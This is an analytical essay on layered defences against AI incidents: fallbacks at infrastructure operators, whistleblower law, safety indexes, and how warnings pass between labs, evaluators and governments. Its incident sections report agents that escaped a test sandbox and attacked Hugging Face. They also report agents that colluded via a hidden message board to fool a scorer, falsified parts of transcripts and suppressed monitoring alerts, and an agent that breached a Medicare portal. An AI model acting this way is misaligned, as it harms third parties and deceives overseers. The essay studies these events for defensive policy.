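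Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to gradually displace human workers, leaving fewer chances for people to intervene in time or reverse course. Fallbacks are therefore urgent, because a company that dismisses its last manual operators will find it expensive to train new ones. Pendleton and colleagues want operators and governments to act now, while changing how AI enters these systems is still affordable. This is a forecast, but it is consistent with Bainbridge's argument and with the experience of Norsk Hydro, which could recruit retired staff only because they had once done the work by hand.

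Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, summarises five reviews that found a similar pattern, each carried out by a different organisation in its own sector. In every sector, even the most capable companies were adopting AI faster than they could govern it. One well-funded programme with review boards and a single approved platform still could not keep up with its staff's use of AI. An operator in that position can't plan for the loss of an AI service because it does not know where it uses AI.

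CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued with partners including Australia and the FBI, sets out four principles for operators. In control systems, AI can spot early signs of faulty equipment, predict maintenance and recommend actions to staff, according to SecurityWeek. In its summary of the advice, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre says operators should test AI continuously, keep it under human oversight and include it in their incident response plans. Those plans are the natural place to write down how staff will work without AI.

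Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that the US government designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. It argues that existing rules do not adequately manage risks to the whole sector (ARI, 2026). According to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026), the group warns that an attack on AI infrastructure could spread through several industries, and that many AI companies and computing resources are concentrated in one country. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) treats uninterrupted computing as a national security priority.

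Better protection for data centres would make outages rarer. But it may also encourage hospitals and utilities to depend more heavily on AI, and they would be no better prepared when an outage came. Federal money for protecting data centres would do more good if some of it paid for their customers' fallbacks.

### Britain's October measures

Narayan, the British AI minister, announced a set of defences on 12 October 2026. Two pilot schemes had already used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems, and he said he would extend the work. A central monitoring service had helped cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. Faster fixes help prevent attacks by removing more than four-fifths of the time in which an attacker can use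 a known flaw, but they don't help a hospital whose systems have already failed.

Two other measures come closer to fallbacks. The UK AI Security Institute, the National Cyber Security Centre and a government department will work out how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and contain them. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that the government is also considering changes to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to better protect essential services, such as hospitals and utilities, from AI-related risks. The changes might cover reporting of serious incidents and near misses.

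Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, replied that the plans contain "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She also noted that a reporting duty might apply only to the operators of essential services, which are the victims, and not to the AI companies. A hospital can report that its scheduling system behaved oddly, but it often can't tell whether the cause was a model update, an attack or its own mistake, which the laboratory might know within minutes.

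### Why operators prepare too little

Funding is probably the weakest point of this layer, because a fallback costs money every year and in most years nobody uses it. Suppose a utility has a 2% chance each year of a failure that would cost the public $500 million, and the utility would bear 10% of that cost. A fallback that prevented the loss would be worth $10 million a year to the public but only $1 million a year to the utility. If the fallback costs $3 million a year, a utility that paid for it would lose $2 million a year on average, even though the public would benefit.

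The utility's managers will also see little evidence that the money was well spent. If the chance of a failure is 2% a year, the probability of ten years without one is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. A manager who cancels the drills and sells the spare equipment will therefore most likely leave with a good record. Drills are especially tempting to cut because nobody notices that staff have forgotten what to do until there is an emergency.

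The Australian Signals Directorate points out that preparing fallbacks also helps with storms, accidents and ordinary breakdowns. A utility that counts all of these will find a stronger case for spending. But some of the benefit still goes to the public, so operators will tend to spend too little unless a regulator sets a minimum or the government pays part of the bill. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration and calls for operational resilience to become a central aim of American AI security policy.

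Operators that plan separately can also overlook that their fallbacks depend on the same supplier, as when ten hospitals all rely on one cloud company for theirs. Only someone who can see all the plans, such as a regulator, is likely to notice.

Some harms would remain even if every operator had an excellent fallback. A hospital can go back to paper after an attack, but it can't make stolen patient records secret again. A pandemic caused by an engineered virus would be far worse. Clean copies of software don't slow the spread of disease, and manual operation makes a service depend more on healthy staff. If a waterworks needs 10 people to run normally and 30 to run by hand, its fallback may fail as soon as a third of its workforce is ill.

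## Civil society and whistleblowers

If a laboratory knows why a hospital's AI system failed but keeps quiet, the facts may come out only through an employee, a journalist or a lawsuit.

This layer consists of people and groups with no official power over AI: employees who speak out, journalists, academics, campaign groups, projects that rate companies, and people who sue. They do three jobs.

Outside researchers can find problems that official channels miss. In 2023 a Stanford researcher found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. Its publishers then took it offline. Anyone could download LAION-5B, but frontier laboratories keep their training data secret, so outside investigators depend much more on insiders.

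When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in vested shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that the law offered him little protection, but that OpenAI backed down in response to media coverage.

**Giving governments a public mandate.** Legislators find it easier to restrict a rich industry when voters are asking them to.

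Civil society groups and whistleblowers count as a layer of defence, even though they cannot switch off a model, because they can change what laboratories and governments do after other checks have failed. They also make the other layers less dependent on laboratories for information, since an employee can report what managers have left out.

Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents and pay damages. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google. The claims allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. But such a claim comes only after someone has died, and a settlement may keep the documents secret.

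### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the tools would be used to slow development if that ever became necessary. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

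Amodei and two other co-founders of Anthropic signed the letter. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The letter was therefore hardly whistleblowing, and it is weak evidence of what employees would say against their employers' wishes. Its value was in the third job, because a government can dismiss campaigners who say that AI may need to slow down more easily than it can dismiss the people who build it.

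*Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir's (2026) copy of the launch-day list of signatories, shows that 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some may dislike publicity, and others may have worried about their careers, even though senior executives were on the list.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in early September after three years of pretraining research at Anthropic and OpenAI. In posts on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts.

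Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Giving up the money makes his sincerity more credible, though not necessarily his forecast. Support from a colleague who stayed may be better evidence for his forecast. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

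Coxon disclosed little that an official could investigate. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, but that he feared what competitive pressure would lead to later. His resignation therefore did more to increase pressure to act than to uncover facts.

A week later, senators were discussing a bill that would let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill would also have let the secretary send government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that alarm had grown after Coxon's resignation, but that the bill was unlikely to pass because President Trump considered existing powers adequate. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29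 September.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". In a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and gave no details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

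The researchers dispute this. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not explain what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.

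In their open letter, the researchers say that Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). They also deny being the source of a September article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model (Geo News, *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy*, 2026).

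Both accounts concern the handling of information, but they conflict over whether the researchers broke the rules and whether that was the real reason for dismissing them. Outsiders can't settle this without the messages and the investigation file, which OpenAI has not published. A court could order the company to produce them.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did sign an agreement with METR in November, although a narrower one than METR had proposed. The effect on the remaining staff could be more serious. Even if OpenAI was right about all three researchers, a colleague who doesn't know what they did wrong can't tell how much she may safely say to an evaluator.

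### What whistleblower law covers

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Sayidali and colleagues point out that these laws did not help the 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in 2024, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if the conduct they report is legal. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel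 for reports.

The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people:

| | California's SB 53 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 | Security weaknesses; breaches of federal law; failure to respond properly to a specific danger |
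| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Congress, the Justice Department, their own employer |
| Main remedies | Court orders against retaliation; legal fees | Reinstatement; double back pay |

SB 53 might not have protected Coxon, since his job was pretraining. Neither measure lists journalists or outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports. Korbak's warnings to his managers might qualify for protection under SB 53 if a court accepted that the loss of monitoring is a specific and substantial danger, but his conversations with METR probably would not qualify.

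Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and the Senate referred it to a committee the same day. Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still listed that referral as the latest step in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Twenty-two groups endorsed the bill in a letter that Grassley's office publicised in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, so a lack of support is not the obvious problem. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce a new one.

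Even under a strong law, employees can struggle to prove retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, weeks after objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her departure. SB 53's rule on the burden of proof should help in disputes like this, but an employee must first show that her report played a part in the employer's decision, and the evidence may be in her managers' messages.

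### The AI Safety Index

Outsiders can also scrutinise laboratories without a leak, by collecting and comparing what the companies have published. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the Statement on Superintelligence, does this twice a year. For its summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. It also sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, and the institute averaged their grades within each area and across areas.

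| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

In the index, "existential safety" covers preparation for extreme risks from future AI, and governance includes whistleblowing policy. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. It makes such retreats easier to see, because readers would otherwise have to compare several versions of each company's own documents.

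The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so a company that conceals a problem may score higher than one that admits it. OpenAI ranked first for risk assessment in the July index, the same month its agents attacked Hugging Face. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform in use.

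Averages can also hide a serious concern. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's first place with its reported link to a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. The experts also criticised the company's military work, but military use is only one of nine indicators in one area. A minimum standard that companies could not offset with good marks elsewhere would address this better than an average.

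### Donors and affiliations

Critics object that groups like these are not neutral. Much of the money for AI safety work comes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its main funder is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. Many of the people involved belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and gives high priority to risks from AI.

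The Future of Life Institute's large donors include Elon Musk, who gave it $10 million in 2015, and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. The institute runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, according to a news list alongside its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. It therefore grades companies that it wants governments to regulate. Two of its grading indicators reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing its Statement on Superintelligence.

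Those two indicators can't change the overall grades much. They are two of ten in one of six areas, and the top mark is 4.3. If the experts weighted the ten equally, the most a company could gain from both is

4.3 × (2/10) × (1/6) ≈ 0.14

OpenAI's overall score is 0.27 above Google DeepMind's, so this would not change their order. There is also no obvious sign that Musk's donation bought favour, since his own AI company, xAI, got an F.

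Whether a leaked document is genuine does not depend on who paid the person who found it. The AI industry also has money and interests of its own. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million.

These replies address what campaigners publish better than what they neglect. If the main donors care more about human extinction than about software that wrongly rejects benefit claims, fewer people will investigate the software. Disclosing the donors does not fix that. Trade unions, consumer groups and newspapers with other sources of income can do some of the neglected work.

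### Letters, elections and influence

In November 2026, voters gave Congress something like a mandate to act on AI and data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. But the poll combined AI with data centres, and a voter worried about electricity bills may have no view on AI systems that escape control.

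A month later, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. It is unclear whether the letter, Coxon or the campaigners influenced the bills, because the Hugging Face attack, further incidents and the election all happened in the same few months, and any of them could have moved legislators.

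A simple calculation shows why the order of events proves little. Suppose a law has a 30% chance of passing without a letter and a 40% chance with it, and that the letter can only help. If the law passes, the probability that it would have failed without the letter is

(0.4 − 0.3) / 0.4 = 25%

The letter usefully raised the odds that the law would pass, but three times out of four it would have passed without the letter. In practice, nobody knows the chance of passage with or without the letter.

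It is also hard to tell why companies change their internal rules. In July the index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, and by November OpenAI had adopted such a rule. The attack on Hugging Face is a more likely cause than the recommendation. The cause is clearer in Kokotajlo's case, because OpenAI backed down within days of the press reporting a specific contract.

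Letters that fail also attract less notice, which makes letters in general look more effective than they are. In 2023 Hickok and Rotenberg, with a youth group, wrote to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, asking him to hold public hearings on AI. They recall in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026) that he held nine closed-door forums instead.

### Leaks, retaliation and short attention

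The layer's weakest point is that outsiders can rarely find a hidden danger unless an insider decides to tell them. If n employees know about it and each has an independent probability q of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 20 employees know about a problem and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 64%. If a colleague's dismissal frightens them and halves each person's chance of reporting, this falls to 40%. If only three people know, it falls from 14% to 7%. The true figures are probably lower, because employees who share the same fear tend to stay silent together. When a laboratory limits access to its secrets for good security reasons, fewer employees know about problems, so a warning is less likely.

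Retaliation can deter whistleblowers even when it is legal or hard to prove. A researcher with unvested shares, a visa that depends on her job and few possible employers has a lot to lose, and a court might take years to decide her case. Many people will wait to speak up until they have left, when their information is already out of date.

Even when a warning comes out, it may not hold public attention for long. The Senate talks stalled about three weeks after Coxon resigned. The election suggests that general concern about AI lasts longer, but that concern does not make anyone answer an employee's question about a particular model.

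## How warnings and evidence pass between the layers

An employee's disclosure, an evaluator's finding or a hospital's fault log prevents harm only if it reaches somebody who can act on it. The layers can pass each other warnings, evidence or authority. A laboratory passes on a warning when it phones a hospital to say that a model has started to suggest wrong doses, and evidence if it also sends the faulty answers. A health ministry passes on authority when it tells hospitals in advance that they may disconnect a national system without asking permission.

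| Who needs it | What they need | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators | Access to models, records and staff | Laboratories |
| Governments | Findings about dangerous models, with enough evidence to act on | Evaluators, laboratories |
| Critical infrastructure operators | Early warning of which systems are at risk and what to look for | Laboratories, governments |
| Laboratories | Reports of attacks and faults, with times and logs | Victims, including operators |
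| Civil society | Facts it is free to publish | All of the others |

A danger has to get past every layer, whereas a warning has to survive every hand-off. Suppose an evaluator warns a laboratory, which tells a ministry, which tells a cybersecurity agency, which tells a hospital. If each of these four hand-offs works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the hospital hears of the danger with probability

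0.9⁴ ≈ 66%

A second route of the same length that failed independently of the first would raise this to about 88%. A single direct call from the evaluator to the hospital would do slightly better, at 90%, if the evaluator's contract allowed it.

### The timing condition

The warning also has to arrive early enough. For a response to prevent most of a harm,

t(detect) + t(notify) + t(decide) + t(act) < t(harm)

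The four terms on the left are the time until somebody notices the danger, the time the warning takes to reach a person who can act, the time that person takes to choose a response, and the time needed to carry out the response. The term on the right is the time from the start of the danger until most of the harm is done.

Suppose a faulty model update goes out at midnight, and nurses will give the first wrong doses at eight in the morning. The laboratory notices after three hours and reaches the hospital an hour later. The night manager takes an hour to decide, and staff need two hours to switch to paper. They finish at seven, an hour before the first doses. If the laboratory instead emails an inbox that nobody opens until nine, the first patients get the wrong doses even though the hospital has an excellent paper system.

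Saving an hour is equally useful at any step, so it makes sense to look for the longest step. In the two best-documented control incidents of 2026, the longest delays came at different steps.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had turned off some of their safeguards to measure their full ability, and had put them in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, though nobody had told them to attack anyone outside the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

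OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before that:

- On 26 May or thereabouts, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and came across the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue.
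- On 5 July a second alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI shut the service down the same day and made repairs.
- On 7 July the hacking tests resumed. Agents were back on the internet the next day.

The attack came about 46 days after the first of these observations and 14 days after the first alert. Detection was reasonably quick on both occasions in the summer. The problem was the decisions that followed, which a failed hand-off inside OpenAI helps explain. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed, although one of their own teams had seen it in May.

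Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI partly concedes this, saying that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The signals do look clearer now than they did to an engineer on call, who had an explanation for the alert and no reason to expect an attack on another company.

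Hugging Face found the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack that week. Staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines, told law enforcement and advised users to replace their access keys.

Safeguards in one layer also hindered defenders in another. When Hugging Face asked commercial frontier models to help analyse the attacker's commands, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that it could run on its own computers, and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It advises other companies to choose and check such a model before they need it. OpenAI has since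 admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders.

Each company had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face could see what the attacker had done but not whose model it was, and OpenAI had the agents' records but had not connected them with a victim. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. It investigated further after another alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI made a public disclosure on 21 July.

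| Layer | What it knew, and when | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory (OpenAI) | Saw unauthorised activity from late May; connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July | Resumed tests on 7 July; stopped the hacking test on 20 July and all use of the main model involved on 25 July |
| Operator (Hugging Face) | Found the intrusion in the week of 13 July; learned the source on 20 July | Contained the attack, told law enforcement, published a warning on 16 July |
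| Governments | Had Hugging Face's report by 16 July | Issued a California subpoena in September, federal guidance on 16 October and a California lawsuit on 16 November |
| Evaluators | Had measured the models' growing skill at long cyberattacks; saw records of this one from 29 July | Published an investigation on 26 August |
| Civil society | Learned of the attack from the companies' statements | Questioned OpenAI and drew attention to gaps in the law |

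Hugging Face isn't an essential service like a hospital, but it acted as the operator in this case. It was also the only layer that roughly met the timing condition. Most of the harm occurred within about two days, and OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers a week after those two days ended. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. By then the attack was over, so the authorities could not have stopped it.

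### The investigation by METR and Redwood Research

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they worked together on ways to fool the automated scorer.

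The investigation corrected the public record on at least one point. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement, on 21 July, that the agents' aim was to get the test answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that their main aim seemed to be to learn how the scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because locking away the answers would not have removed that aim.

Researchers who evaluated agent transcripts found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, though only on a small scale. A transcript is the main evidence of what an agent did, so anyone who receives one in a hand-off needs a second record that the agent could not access.

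The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, although the original plan was for two days. OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions about the data, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts on the last visit. The extra time helped because, until that visit, they had mistaken an agent's name, which appeared throughout the agents' messages, for a phase of a project.

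Three people could not read some 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 in free computing credits, so at least part of the analysis probably ran on the company's own models. The results may still be right, but a model might share blind spots with the agents it is examining.

OpenAI set the limits of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded the warnings of May, OpenAI's own response and its planned repairs. Nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited how much of the agents' raw reasoning the researchers could quote. The researchers took no fee, and they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

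The researchers disclose a subtler limit in a footnote. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and they deserve credit for disclosing the pressure.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the investigation ran to 91 pages and OpenAI's own account, published the same day, to 37. OpenAI read the investigation before publication, and its feedback led to some corrections and edits. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's account beforehand, and confirming its claims was outside their remit.

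METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes as well as behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower one first so that others get the basic facts sooner. That would be a sensible compromise for operators, who need to know within a day what to look for but can wait months to learn why it happened.

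### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, four months after the attack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He argues that this conduct makes OpenAI a public nuisance and violates the state's unfair competition law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He is asking the court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

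OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new procedure for identifying misbehaving agents, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

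California's suit against OpenAI is partly a dispute over information the state requested. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in September and says the company has not answered its detailed questions, so the full extent of the problem is unknown (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). A court can order a company to produce documents that METR could only request.

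But the suit may also make companies less willing to publish. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including one in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A lawyer at another laboratory might well advise it to write less down. Aviation has partly solved this problem. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates American plane crashes to find the cause and assigns no legal blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that AI companies should give a neutral body the same sort of access, and that the law should compel them if they refuse.

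### The Medicare portal

In the second case, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into the system behind a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent broke in on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia) and retrieved some data that was not public. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

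OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. Documents that a minister released in November, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. The company therefore took up to 55 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it.

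The report then went to an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Staff began checking the reported flaw the following Monday. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. The government was not confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September.

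Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public two days later and called both the delay and the manner of the notification unacceptable. He promised that an inquiry would examine why Australia's security agencies had not noticed the breach themselves, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee.

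Albanese was right to ask about his own agencies. Hugging Face detected its intruder within days, which gave OpenAI something to compare with its own records. Services Australia noticed nothing, so discovery depended on the laboratory. An operator that can detect an intruder shortens the first step of the timing condition and gives the laboratory a reason to search its logs.

### What two mild cases can't show

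Neither incident did much damage. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that the Medicare data was "not particularly sensitive" and had since been published. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to improve a test score, not to destroy anything. Someone with the same access who intended harm could have done far more damage in the same two days.

Delays that were embarrassing in these cases might be disastrous in others. Suppose the number of computers infected by malicious code doubles every six hours. A warning that comes a day late would arrive when 16 times as many computers are infected. A delay of a week, the time it took OpenAI to identify its agents, would leave few computers to protect.

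Some severe harms would be easier to notice than others. A grid operator would know about a blackout without hearing from a laboratory, but would still need to know whether the AI system that caused it was about to cause another. An engineered virus might spread for weeks before doctors recognised it, which would leave more time to act but make detection much slower.

People may also behave differently when the stakes are higher. A company could hand over its records at once because lives depended on them, or its lawyers could delay the handover because it faced criminal charges. Two cases in which nobody was hurt do not indicate which would happen.

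The known cases are also a biased sample, because somebody had to detect and disclose each one. Other known delays are closer to Medicare's than to Hugging Face's. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security firm Mitiga, gives two examples. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. Breaches that nobody has found yet will have even longer delays.

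### The federal practices of October 2026

On 16 October the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten recommended practices for incidents that arise when laboratories train or test AI agents. An article in the National Law Review sets out the agencies' two main definitions.

A control incident must involve significant "uninstructed" actions that violate the operator's limits. This excludes anything the operator or an attacker told the agent to do, so a criminal hijacking an agent doesn't count, even if the victim suffers the same damage. A near-miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

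A laboratory, a hospital and a ministry can all use shared definitions without first arguing about what happened. The definitions also make clear that some cases companies might prefer to treat as routine are incidents. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service. Under the new definitions, this was a control incident in its own right, six days before the attack on Hugging Face.

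The practices would then have called for more than OpenAI did. A laboratory should verify that its containment works before it restarts, for instance by replaying the incident to see whether the improved controls would have caught it, and senior leaders should be satisfied with the remaining risk. OpenAI restarted after two days, and the responsible leaders did not know about the message board. A proper review would probably have delayed the restart, but it might not have prevented the attack, because the agents got out the second time through a different, previously unknown flaw.

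Three of the ten practices concern reporting:

1. Tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their responders.
2. Meet all legal duties to report to the government, then voluntarily share further details of incidents and near-misses with NIST's and the NSA's AI centres.
3. Share information with the public where required.

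Reports of near-misses could be the most valuable, because they reveal weaknesses before anybody gets hurt. But companies have the least reason to send them, since nobody outside the company knows that anything happened.

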